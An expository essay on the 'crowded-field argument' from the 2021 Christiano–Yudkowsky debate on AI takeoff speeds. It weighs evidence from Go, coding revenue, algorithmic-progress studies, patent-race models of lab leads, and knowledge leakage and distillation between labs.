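# The crowded-field argument: whether many labs find valuable AI advances at the same time

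## The claim and the 2021 debate over it

The crowded-field argument is that no single artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory finds a large gain that the others lack. When an advance is worth a lot of money, many groups look for it. Between them they have already made the improvements that are large for the effort they take, which people in the debate call low-hanging fruit. The remaining improvements are hard to make and small. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended this view in a series of online conversations in autumn 2021 against Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

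If the argument holds, no lab suddenly gets far ahead of all the others, and neither does any AI system inside one. Scott Alexander explains why this matters in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. If progress is gradual, people can see problems coming and test weaker systems first, but ordinary political and economic competition determines the outcome and nobody controls it. There is little warning if one actor jumps ahead, so the safety work has to be ready beforehand. That actor then has complete control, which Alexander considers a possible advantage if the actor is sensible.

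Both men were arguing about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from a modest to an overwhelming effect on the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose categories AI Impacts reproduces, calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Christiano instead calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. World output now takes about 25 years to double, so even a slow takeoff in his sense would still be the fastest growth in world output on record.

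The state of the art is the best result so far on a given task. A lead is the number of months between the first and second labs reaching a given capability. An unshared jump is a large gain in capability that one lab makes and no rival can match for some time. Christiano doubts that unshared jumps will happen close to the point where AI transforms the world.

### From "Takeoff speeds" to the chat logs

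The debate began before 2021. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to change the world as the Industrial Revolution did, through decades of inventions by many people. Yudkowsky thought the change might take between a few hours and a few years. Christiano later took up Hanson's side. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous, distributed acceleration, and argued for the second. His main reason was that a somewhat worse version of a world-changing AI would be easier to build and would already change the world.

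That reasoning doesn't depend on there being many labs, but another passage in the essay does. Christiano argued that if somebody can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth somebody's while to raise half as much, train an AI that could merely transform the world, and collect six months of absurd profits. This works only if there was somebody at that earlier date with money and a fair idea of what to build. The crowded-field argument is meant to explain why there would be.

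Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay on 14 and 15 September 2021, first through Yudkowsky's section-by-section comments and then live. A week later they continued with Ajeya Cotra, who was known for a method of forecasting when transformative AI would arrive. The last round ran into November, with comments from Rohin Shah, Beth Barnes, Richard Ngo and Holden Karnofsky. MIRI deliberately published the logs nearly unedited, and in them the two men talk past each other, lose patience and propose bets they never quite settle. Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, which puts him closer to the other side than the debate format might lead readers to think.

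### Two premises, offered as tendencies

The clearest statement of Christiano's position came late. When Christiano and Yudkowsky talked on 4 November, Yudkowsky had just offered EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from very little play, as a possible refutation. Christiano answered with two general expectations:

1. If a bunch of people are working on a domain and making steady, slow progress, a giant jump is surprising, and most of the total progress will not come from such jumps.
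2. If a domain is worth a lot of money, a bunch of people will generally be trying.

Transformative AI would be worth an enormous amount of money, so the second premise implies that many people will be working on it. The first premise then implies that it should arrive without giant jumps.

Christiano had said much the same in September. He said that it is easier to improve things on which people have spent little, and that it is "also a separate prediction" that people will spend heavily on all the relevant technologies. One can accept the first premise and reject the second. Yudkowsky had to draw a third assumption out of him, that the line of research leading to transformative AI must be in the mainstream and not in some odd corner that looked unprofitable a few months before. Christiano agreed that something like this was "definitely a load-bearing assumption", and added that he expected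 more work on that line than language models were getting in 2021.

He offered the premises as descriptions of what is typically true, not as laws. How likely he considers a jump depends on how fast the field was already moving, how many people had aimed at that particular measure before, and how many aimed at it this time. These facts can lower the probability, but in his words "it never becomes 0 probability". A single jump therefore can't refute the view, which may make it seem unfalsifiable. However, he said that big AI applications that come from clever insights in uncrowded fields would count against it. Closer to transformative AI, he thought even one such example would be a serious challenge.

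In the comments under the September log, Yudkowsky and Christiano estimated the probability that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, while Christiano began below 4% and moved to about 8%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-level scores within days of each other. On those estimates, the result favours Yudkowsky by about two to one, which is modest evidence. It is also a poor test of the first premise, because Christiano had said in 2021 that theorem-proving had seen little investment and probably had many easy improvements left. Two labs reached the standard at about the same time, so this was hardly a case of one lab jumping ahead alone.

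### Yudkowsky's picture

Yudkowsky thinks the second premise would hold only on a better-run planet than ours. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a secret, something knowable that is not yet widely known. As he reads it, Christiano's argument requires a world with no secrets left about AI, where every promising path already has several funders who know roughly what it is worth. Such a world would rule out one funder spending a billion dollars on the key path before anyone else had spent a hundred million on it, which Yudkowsky thinks could happen on Earth. In his view, a trillion dollars might go into what looks like AI research while the decisive system is a strange prototype outside the mainstream. He compares this to the Wright brothers' Flyer, which accounted for little of what the world was then spending on machines for travel. He says advances often come where "investment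 wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap".

Yudkowsky's other model is the human species, which he compares to a corporation that won the whole race "with zero competitors". Christiano preferred to say that the competitors were tens of millions of years behind, but granted that on this point the history looks more like Yudkowsky's model than his own. Yudkowsky then imagined an investor in fast animals, free to copy any trick from any other species. As late as a thousand years ago, that investor would have envied falcons and ignored humans, who weren't the fastest runners. General intelligence didn't make a species faster until there was a great deal of it. If AI is similar, many capable investors could all be improving the current leaders and overlooking the approach that will later surpass them.

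This rests on Yudkowsky's belief that there is a core of general intelligence which, once found, opens many domains at once. He compares the change to the reaction in a nuclear pile becoming self-sustaining. Rob Bensinger raised a related worry in the follow-up conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky: there might be a reachable algorithm, unlike current methods, that reasons about science as well as a person does and needs little computing power. I think this is the hardest objection for the first premise to answer, because whether such an algorithm exists is a fact about the physical world. Money can affect only who finds it and when.

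Christiano answers partly that evolution is a bad guide, because natural selection can't raise capital or hire, whereas people form large coalitions that systematically beat small ones. He also relies on a distinction both men accepted, between an innovation and an industry. He says innovations do appear suddenly, but they start out small and not very useful, and by the time they matter they have attracted money and people and begun to improve the way an industry does. The Flyer, for example, had to get much better before it was important. He treats the atomic bomb as the outer limit of what is plausible, and notes that the country that built it accounted for roughly 35% of the world's spending on munitions. This is a fair reply to the picture of a cheap prototype from a neglected area, but it is less reassuring about concentration, since the biggest spender did get there alone.

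### Small steps, simultaneous discovery, short leads

People who make the crowded-field argument tend to treat three predictions as one: that advances are small, that several labs make the same discovery at about the same time, and that leads are short. Any of these can be false while another is true.

Suppose every lab scores 40 on a test marked from 0 to 100. Two labs then independently discover the same training method, and both score 75 in the same week. That is a large jump, but neither lab has much of a lead over the other. This should slightly reassure people who worry about one company pulling far ahead, but not those who were counting on gradual warning.

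Suppose two labs each gain one point a month, and the second started 24 points behind. Neither makes a large jump, but the first stays two years ahead for as long as both keep that pace, because its lead in time is the gap divided by the follower's speed. If both labs slow to half a point a month, the same gap becomes a four-year lead, so smaller steps can go with longer leads.

The simultaneity claim can also be false on its own. Suppose one lab finds the method that takes it from 40 to 75 when nobody else was close. Within three months, some of its engineers have moved to other labs, rivals have studied the product, and everyone has caught up. The lead was short because the other labs copied the method, and none of them discovered it independently.

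Christiano's premises directly imply the first prediction. Simultaneous discovery follows only if several labs are also looking for the same thing at the same time and can tell that it is worth having before anyone has it. For example, both premises would be true if a hundred teams each found a different 1% improvement, but no two teams would have discovered the same thing.

The prediction of short leads also needs extra assumptions about how close together the labs start, how much each can spend and how easily they copy one another. Yudkowsky's best example here is chipmaking, a model case of an industry that advances through many small innovations backed by billions in investment. He noted that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC nevertheless had "a bit of an unshared advantage", as Intel had before it. This counts against the prediction of short leads but not against the prediction of small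 steps. Earlier in the same conversation, Christiano had said that pulling ahead is hard where firms invest hundreds of billions, but conceded that it "could still happen".

The faster the world is changing, the shorter a lead must be to be harmless. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated in 2019 that if AI brings something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should be enough to overpower the rest of the world. He later decided that his original argument was wrong. But in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he also reports, with some surprise, that Christiano had agreed with part of the conclusion. Christiano thought a major world power might well pull far enough ahead to win a war handily, but he found it implausible that a corporation would.

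## Why heavy investment should leave only small steps

Christiano's first premise, that a busy field rarely makes giant jumps, rests on his distinction between innovation and industry. The few people working on an innovation can improve it a lot, because nobody has tried the obvious things yet. In an industry, many people have already tried the obvious things, and each further improvement adds a little to a large total.

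Yudkowsky tested this with an imaginary AI system that is useless until somebody tells its builders about batch normalisation, a technique that keeps the numbers passing between a neural network's layers in a workable range. Christiano agreed that individual projects get gains like that all the time. He didn't expect them at the state of the art, "because the projects at sota have picked the low hanging fruit". A team that is far behind can gain a lot from one borrowed idea, but the leading team has already used the ideas everybody knows.

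He based this on the premise that making something valuable nearly always takes a lot of work, which he considered a strong regularity in the history of technology. He was slightly less sure of his second premise, that money attracts people, but thought either premise would help the argument if the other failed.

He also appealed to the law of large numbers. Suppose a year's progress is the sum of many independent improvements, each of which typically differs from its expected size by about 100%. With four improvements of the same expected size, the year's total will typically differ from its expected value by about 50%. With a hundred, the difference will be only about 10%, so the graph of progress looks smooth. But this works only if no single improvement is large enough to dominate the total.

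Christiano allowed for exceptions. A newcomer improving faster than the established teams might overtake them with a large jump. Spending could also rise too suddenly for researchers to have already found the easy gains. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the world's total spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

### A model of the search

A simple model, which nobody proposed in the debate, illustrates how heavy investment could use up the large gains. Let v be an idea's visible value, meaning the value searchers can see in it before anyone has found it. Suppose labs search for each idea with effort proportional to v. The chance that the idea is still unfound after t years is then exp(−cvt), where c measures how productive the searching is.

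With c = 0.1, an idea with v = 10 has a 5% chance of remaining undiscovered after three years of search, while an idea with v = 1 has a 74% chance. On average, the labs need one year to find the first idea and ten years to find the second.

The best remaining ideas become less valuable over time. If a field starts with equally many ideas of every value, the ideas that contribute the most to the remaining value have v = 1/(ct), which is about 3.3 after three years, 1 after ten years and 0.33 after thirty.

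But this describes a fixed stock of ideas, and new ones become workable as computers get faster. If an idea worth 10 becomes workable every five years, the labs will still find one about every five years, and more searching only means they find it sooner after it becomes workable.

Christiano argues that innovations start out barely useful, so an idea is worth less when people find it sooner. He said the key question was whether people build the first version before or after it would be a very big deal, and he answered "somewhat before". On this view, an idea's value v starts near zero, and labs notice the idea while v is still rising.

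The model doesn't rule out large gains from ideas whose value nobody can see beforehand. Suppose an idea is worth 100 but looks worth 1. Labs will search only as hard as they would for an idea worth 1, so it has a 74% chance of staying undiscovered for three years and a 37% chance for ten. Whoever finds it gains 100. If an idea looks worthless, people will find it only by accident or because somebody is funding unpromising work.

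The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, may be a real example. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't have predicted its importance from a description, and Christiano replied that he didn't think anyone could have.

### Go, where few people had been trying

The board game Go was the most awkward case for Christiano in 2021, because DeepMind's programs had improved so quickly on earlier programs. He tried to measure the jump in Elo, a rating scale on which a 200-point advantage means winning about three games in four.

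Before DeepMind, Go programs had gained roughly 200 rating points a year. Christiano put AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. That gain would have taken 16 years at the old rate but took about five, which put AlphaZero about 11 years ahead of the earlier trend. He attributed at least two of those years to the extra computing power it used during play, and warned that ratings based on self-play exaggerate differences among the strongest programs. He had first guessed that AlphaZero was five or six years ahead, but his final estimate was about ten, which he admitted was much larger.

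The first AlphaGo looks less dramatic on his figures because it was close to the existing trend. Go programs had been improving by about one stone, the traditional unit of handicap, each year. By DeepMind's own estimate, the version that beat the European champion was four or five stones better than the programs of four years earlier, and one of those stones came from extra computing power.

Yudkowsky distrusted the unit. He thought that going from strong amateur to professional in four years was an enormous leap, and that someone could always find a measure that made it look predictable in hindsight. Christiano pointed out that his own graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

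He attributes the jump to how little people had spent on Go before. One programmer had written most of Zen, a leading program, and DeepMind then brought a large team and far more computing power. He is treating Go as its own field, which Yudkowsky disputed. Low spending plausibly explains why a jump was possible, but we can't conclude from this that heavy spending would have prevented one.

Chess would be a better test, since programmers had competed at it for decades. Yudkowsky guessed that a graph of chess ratings would show a small jump for Deep Blue and another for DeepMind's programs. Christiano posted a list of chess ratings by year, but it ended too early to show the full effect of neural networks. He said he didn't know how large that effect was.

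### What Codex was supposed to earn

Christiano also made a forecast about an industry he expected to become crowded. OpenAI had just released Codex, a model that writes code, and he thought it would earn little compared with what AI research cost. He expected its value to quickly reach some starting point below $10 million a year, then double every year. Yudkowsky wouldn't commit to a path. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it.

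Four doublings from $10 million in 2021 give a forecast of $160 million for 2025, but coding assistants earned far more. Anthropic announced that Claude Code had reached a run rate of $1 billion in November 2025, six months after its general release. Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, announced the same run rate that month. Run rates project recent sales over a full year, so they aren't quite the same as annual revenue, but these two products alone were earning at more than 12 times the forecast rate. Growth from $10 million to $2 billion in four years means nearly quadrupling each year.

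Christiano badly underestimated the growth, but he could still be right about small steps, because a market can quadruple every year while the technology improves gradually. Claude Code didn't create the market, since GitHub had been selling its Copilot assistant since 2022. Christiano and Yudkowsky had also both said in 2021 that income would be an imperfect measure. Christiano noted that programmers might be slow to adopt a tool even if its abilities jumped, and Yudkowsky noted that competition could keep earnings well below the product's value to its users.

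### Thresholds

Yudkowsky's main objection is that a small technical step can have a huge effect. He compares AI to a nuclear pile, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous one. At k = 0.999, a burst of neutrons shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its size after 10,000 generations. At k = 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky points out that an almost self-sustaining pile did exist before the first self-sustaining one, but only an hour before, and it produced little power.

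He says the same of chimpanzees, which he estimates have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but nowhere near 10% of the human impact on the world. His AI example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which could begin to replace other methods when its predecessor couldn't. If he is right, a crowded field could advance in steps of 1% and still produce a sudden change in what AI can do.

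In reply, Christiano looked for a quantity that changes smoothly across the threshold. He considered how long any given AI system would take to improve itself, without human help, until it was vastly more capable than people. His rough guess was that this time halves each year. At that rate, a system that needs two years would come about 13 years before one that needs two hours, though the gap would be shorter if AI was speeding up research by then.

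Ajeya Cotra found where this fails. She, Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would never improve itself in this way however long it ran, so the time it would need is infinite. At some point that time becomes finite. Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky expects it to drop straight to a fairly short time, while Christiano expects it to drop to a long time and then keep falling. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement.

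Just above the threshold, the number of neutrons in the pile doubles about every 0.69/(k − 1) generations, which is 6,900 generations at k = 1.0001, 690 at k = 1.001 and about seven at k = 1.1. Operators who raise k in tiny steps will see slow growth before fast growth, but those who go from 0.9 to 1.1 in one step won't. People can therefore get warning even when there is a threshold, but how much depends on the size of the technical steps and how long a generation lasts.

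Christiano also argues that an abrupt jump in usefulness from chimpanzees to humans doesn't imply a similar jump in AI. Evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness as people would measure it, so usefulness could change abruptly as a by-product of something else. AI developers are aiming at usefulness directly. If general intelligence is extremely useful, they will accept high costs and slow systems to get an early, weak version of it.

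Yudkowsky found it very plausible that the first general systems would be weak, but he doubted they would stay weak for long once somebody gave them 100 times as much computing power. He also thinks the human case shows that a small change to a brain's design can be enough to reach the core of general intelligence, and that Christiano's point about evolution misses this.

### How often technologies jump

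Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, doubted that any argument about efficient investment could settle whether only small steps remain. Undiscovered physical facts can surprise investors even in a perfectly efficient market. He imagined an alien telling someone in 1800 that new physics would make possible a bomb that could destroy a city. That person couldn't work out from the history of boats and steam engines whether building the bomb would take a government project or just a lone inventor. That depended on the physics, which turned out to require rare materials and a huge engineering effort.

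Bensinger could understand someone ruling out a sudden arrival of general AI if they had a detailed account of how intelligence works and a known way to build it. He couldn't see how the competitiveness of machine-learning research alone could justify that much confidence. He gave little weight to how rarely other technologies take over the world, because general intelligence has already done so once, in humans.

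Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher in the discussion, thought the historical record should count for more. He argued that if new discoveries in many fields very rarely have a large immediate impact, there is probably a common reason, even if nobody knows what it is. In his example, one technology in 20 has such an impact, so the starting probability for a new technology is 5%. Learning that a bomb would use entirely new physics should raise that probability. Shah saw no similar reason to raise it for AI, because he didn't think the human brain was a different kind of thing from a neural network.

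This is a better argument for gradual progress than the claim that investors will have found everything, because it doesn't require investors to know undiscovered facts. But its strength depends on the historical record. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in past technology and measured each one by how many years of earlier progress it represented. They examined 38 trends and found ten events that produced large, well-supported jumps. They had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so their results don't show how often jumps happen in general. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to estimate the frequency without that selection and got 24%. Shah argued that the figure for AI should be lower, perhaps as low as 5%.

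Some of the jumps AI Impacts found were on measures that had little to do with what people wanted. The German army's Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells more than 40 kilometres into the air, six times the previous record for a man-made object. It frightened people in Paris but achieved little militarily. This fits Christiano's view, since the armies were competing to win the war rather than to reach a great height.

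The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic fits Yudkowsky's view better. Aircraft had been improving for years, but they couldn't affect the record for the fastest crossing until one could fly the whole way. It was much faster than any ship, so the record jumped. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that people often cite as a sudden AI breakthrough, didn't qualify as a large jump.

Robin Hanson argues that most of the value of innovation generally comes from many small improvements. For one AI team to get far ahead of everyone else by finding a big improvement, AI research would have to be unusually "lumpy", his term for progress that comes in a few large pieces.

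### How much progress a few ideas account for

Researchers have tried to measure this for language models by estimating how much better methods reduce the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared 103 transformers with 127 other models. It estimated that switching to the transformer cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 7, while all improvements in methods over nine years, including the transformer, cut it by a factor of about 20,000. Because these factors multiply, their shares are calculated from logarithms. The transformer was an important step, but it supplied only about 20% of the total, or nearly two years of progress.

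Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained models themselves and reached a very different answer in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They quote a factor of 60 for the transformer from the same earlier research, which would make the transformer's share about 40%, and their own estimate is higher.

Researchers began with a small transformer and removed individual refinements, such as newer ways of encoding a word's position. Most of the refinements had reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped. Compared with the LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced, all the changes together reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying their separate effects would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

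Gundlach and colleagues then trained larger versions and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extending the curves gives an advantage of about 77-fold at the computing budgets of 2017. At the much larger budgets of 2023, moving from the LSTM to an early transformer gave a 352-fold gain.

The other large gain came from changing how labs divided computing power between model size and training data. Researchers at OpenAI had advised in 2020 that as budgets grew, most of the increase should go into larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that labs should increase model size and training data equally. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this change contributed a factor of 3.7 by 2023, while the remaining improvements in their calculation contributed a combined factor of only 2.6. On a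 logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total gain of about 3,360 times, and the transformer and the Chinchilla change together account for 88%.

In September 2021 Christiano guessed that an LSTM with continuing small fixes would be only about three times less efficient than a transformer. The new figures suggest he greatly underestimated the difference. The comparison isn't entirely fair to him, though, because Gundlach and colleagues used a plain, older LSTM without the later fixes. They acknowledge that better tuning might narrow the gap.

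The 352-fold figure is also a long extrapolation. Their largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, the adjustable numbers learned in training. A small error in the slope of a curve becomes a large error when the curve is extended to 2023 budgets. Their total is also 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000, possibly because they missed many small improvements. Even if small improvements account for that entire gap, the transformer's share is still about 59%, or about 72% when combined with Chinchilla's.

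If these estimates are roughly right, very few ideas produced most of the progress in training efficiency, which is hard to reconcile with Christiano's picture of many small improvements averaging out. He had told Cotra that a new method would be evidence for Yudkowsky's side if it helped as much as making the model ten times larger. A 77-fold saving in computing power meets that threshold if the amount of training data stays fixed, since a model ten times larger then needs ten times the computing power. It falls slightly short if the data grows in proportion to the model, since that takes 100 times the computing power. Christiano did say that he might expect one innovation of that size in any important task.

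However, a few large ideas don't necessarily produce large jumps when measured in time. The computing budgets of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so a 77-fold saving in 2017 was equivalent to about three years of budget growth. The transformer then became more valuable as labs trained larger models, so much of its benefit came over the following years.

Gundlach and colleagues show how misleading a smooth graph can be. They consider a series of ever larger transformers that use mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each word. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but is always twice that of an ordinary transformer trained on the same budget. The rise occurs because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as budgets increase, even with no new ideas.

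The timing of the advances fits Christiano's argument better. The transformer appeared in 2017, before companies were spending billions of dollars on language models, so he could count it as an innovation from a field that wasn't yet crowded. The later refinements to the transformer that Gundlach and colleagues tested were small and made almost no difference to how quickly it improves with scale, which is what he would expect after heavy investment began. Chinchilla is the main exception up to 2023, when their study ends.

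But the search for an advance as important as the transformer may be less crowded than total spending on AI suggests. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an idea whose benefits grow with scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment, and some ideas might make small models worse. In the search model, such an idea has little visible value to anyone who can't afford a large test. Thousands of researchers could try it in small experiments and drop it, and only the few labs with the biggest budgets could find out how valuable it is.

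## Why rival labs should catch up quickly

A rival can catch up with a leading lab by making the same discovery independently or by copying it. These look much alike from outside, since either way the rival releases a similar product soon after. A lab can take steps against copying, but it can't do much about rivals who would have found the idea anyway.

### The arithmetic of a race

Economists have long studied races of this kind, mostly with patents in mind. Glenn Loury (1979), in *Market structure and innovation*, modeled identical firms looking for the same invention. Each firm chooses how much to invest, which determines its chance of succeeding in any given period. The first firm to succeed takes the whole prize.

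Suppose n labs are looking for the same advance and each succeeds at a rate of λ a year, so that a lab working alone would need 1/λ years on average. Together they succeed at a rate of nλ a year, so the first success takes 1/(nλ) years on average. The other n − 1 labs are then still looking. In this model, a lab that has searched for three years is no closer to the answer than one that has just started, so the first lab's lead, the time until a second lab succeeds, averages 1/((n − 1)λ) years.

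In Loury's model, the race ends at the first success because the losers get nothing. To calculate the winner's lead, we have to assume that the losers keep working. AI labs usually have reason to keep going, since the second company to sell a product can still make money from it.

With λ = 0.5, meaning two years for a lab working alone, the averages are:

| Number of labs | Wait for the first success | Lead over the second lab |
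|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 5 | about 5 months | 6 months |
| 20 | about 5 weeks | about 5½ weeks |

Individual leads vary a lot around these averages. With five labs, about one lead in seven lasts more than a year without any unusual cause. The last of the five labs succeeds about four years after the first, so a short lead doesn't mean that every lab has caught up.

If each remaining lab can also copy the first success once it is visible, at a rate of μ a year, the average lead falls to 1/((n − 1)(λ + μ)). With five labs and μ = 1.5, it drops from six months to about six and a half weeks. A lab that relied on copying alone would take eight months on average, but the lead is shorter because it ends when the first of the other four labs succeeds, by copying or independently.

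In this example, the second lab succeeds by copying three times out of four, so two labs that announced the same advance six weeks apart would usually not have discovered it independently.

### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

Real labs aren't equal. In Loury's model, a firm's chance of winning is its success rate divided by the total for all firms. Suppose one of the five labs has a rate of 2.1 and the other four have 0.1 each. The total is still 2.5, so the first success still takes about five months. But the big lab now wins 84% of the time, with an average lead of two and a half years over the next lab. Including the races a small lab wins, the winner's average lead is about 26 months, compared with six months for five equal labs. We therefore can't predict leads well from the total effort in a field unless we also know how evenly the labs share it.

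Counting every interested lab can also make the average lead look too short. If twenty labs want to try an idea but only two can afford a proper test, the average lead is two years rather than five and a half weeks. This could easily happen with ideas whose benefits grow with scale.

Leads stay short only while followers think it's worth continuing, and they may give up. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* drops Loury's assumption that past work is worth nothing and lets a firm's chance of success grow with experience. In its model, if two firms would both lose money by racing to the end, an arbitrarily small head start keeps the follower out. Jennifer Reinganum likewise argued that a reasonable model must let firms change their spending during the race, since a rival could beat them at any time.

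Labs can also all make the same mistake, which is a worse problem for the crowded-field argument. The calculation assumes that they search independently, but they hire from the same universities and read the same papers. Suppose four of the five labs are sure that some approach is a dead end. Their rate of discovering that it works is zero, however much money they have, and the fifth lab keeps its lead until they change their minds and copy it. Yudkowsky's investor in fast animals made this kind of mistake.

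Shared causes can also shorten leads. A published paper or a new chip may make an idea workable for everybody in the same month. Suppose five labs have no chance of success before a paper appears, and each then succeeds at a rate of 2 a year. The first lab's lead over the second averages about six and a half weeks, even though no lab has copied another. Such a short lead is only partly good evidence for a crowded field, because the labs all rely on the same paper. Their discoveries would coincide less often if people stopped publishing.

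### Papers, staff and leaks

AI ideas used to spread largely through publication. For example, other labs built their own transformers from a paper by Google researchers. Even published ideas take time to spread, though. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how long ideas take to move through the American economy. The most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. A citation appears only after somebody has used the idea and written up the result, so rivals learn about it sooner than these figures suggest. The difference between the two lags is more useful than their length, and it suggests that ideas spread more slowly when they stay outside the scientific literature.

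AI companies now withhold or delay publishing some of their best work. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, the training method and the computing power used, citing competition as well as safety. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back strategic papers on generative AI for six months. These examples don't measure how much the industry as a whole withholds, but outsiders now have to guess at basic facts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, labels its record for GPT-5, including an estimate of training compute, "speculative". It labels its record for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, "confident".

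A six-month delay before rivals can copy anything would matter in the five-lab race, but not overwhelmingly. It would raise the average lead from six and a half weeks to about nineteen. The lead doesn't rise further because there is a 63% chance that some rival finds the idea unaided in that time.

Firms also learn about one another's unpublished work. In a 1985 study, the economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms on how quickly their secrets leaked. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Details of how it worked generally leaked within about a year. If rivals take a year on average to copy an advance, so that μ = 1, the lead in the five-lab race is two months. Mansfield's firms probably had longer leads, since a rival that knows how a product works may still be unable to make it.

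Secrets get out partly because researchers change jobs. A researcher who moves to a rival can't take the code but knows which approach worked and, perhaps as usefully, which ones the old employer abandoned. Many of the leading labs are close together in California, which doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining competitors.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists gossip and staff moves among the ways that labs with little computing power might catch up, but says they probably don't favour those labs much. People move both ways between OpenAI and smaller companies such as Mistral. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices. So gossip and staff moves probably do more to keep the richest labs level with one another than to help other labs catch up.

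### Seeing that it can be done

Even if nothing leaks, one lab's success can show its rivals that an advance is possible. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect. Roger Bannister ran the first sub-four-minute mile in May 1954, and John Landy beat his time 46 days later. The example is more ambiguous than people usually suggest, because Landy had been within a few seconds of four minutes since 1952 and might well have broken four minutes anyway.

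In the search model from the previous section, labs take ten years on average to find an idea that is worth 100 but looks worth 1. If a demonstration shows them its true value and they search accordingly, the average falls to about five weeks. The model exaggerates this effect, because seeing a result doesn't tell labs which idea produced it. But it shows why a surprising advance could have a short lead, since labs had neglected the idea only because they didn't know its value before the demonstration.

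AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, gives a better idea of how quickly rivals catch up in practice. A small team of academics built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. They knew the general outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not its exact architecture or training details, which DeepMind published the same day their own paper came out. DeepMind still led on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, with AlphaFold 2 scoring about 90% and RoseTTAFold about 80%. Epoch AI estimates that the academics used roughly half as much computing power as DeepMind. Several labs also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

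Products reveal a little more, because anyone can measure how quickly a model answers and which tasks it fails. Epoch AI, for instance, thinks it plausible, based on speed, that OpenAI's "mini" models have several times fewer parameters than the full-sized versions. A competitor can also run its own tests on a new product to see where it has fallen behind, which helps it decide what to work on next. But companies don't always release their most capable models, and rivals can't test an unreleased model and may not even know that they are behind.

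Even if a lab knew on the day of a rival's release exactly how to rebuild the model, it might still need three months to train its own. If copying can't succeed for the first three months, the average lead in the five-lab race is about fourteen weeks.

Computing power is the bigger obstacle. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI doubts that copying other labs' methods can make up for a tenfold gap, partly because the rich labs copy as well. It also points out that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. They wouldn't need to do that if they could simply copy working methods from the leaders.

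### Learning from a rival's model

Distillation lets a lab skip some of that work by training one model on the outputs of another. The new model gains some of the original's ability without anybody disclosing how the original was made. Labs routinely distill their own models to produce smaller and cheaper ones. A competitor can distill any model it can access, although the terms of service usually forbid it.

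Training one model on another's outputs can work very well on narrow tests. DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. R1 scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems. The Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. DeepSeek trained the smaller models on around 800,000 examples, or about four billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is very little for a language model.

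Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing power a lab needs severalfold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold. Distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks but worse on other tasks, especially those that require recalling a lot of facts. Learning to reason in many different settings also generally takes a lot of trial and error by the new model itself. And while distillation helps a follower get close to the leader, it doesn't by itself help the follower get ahead.

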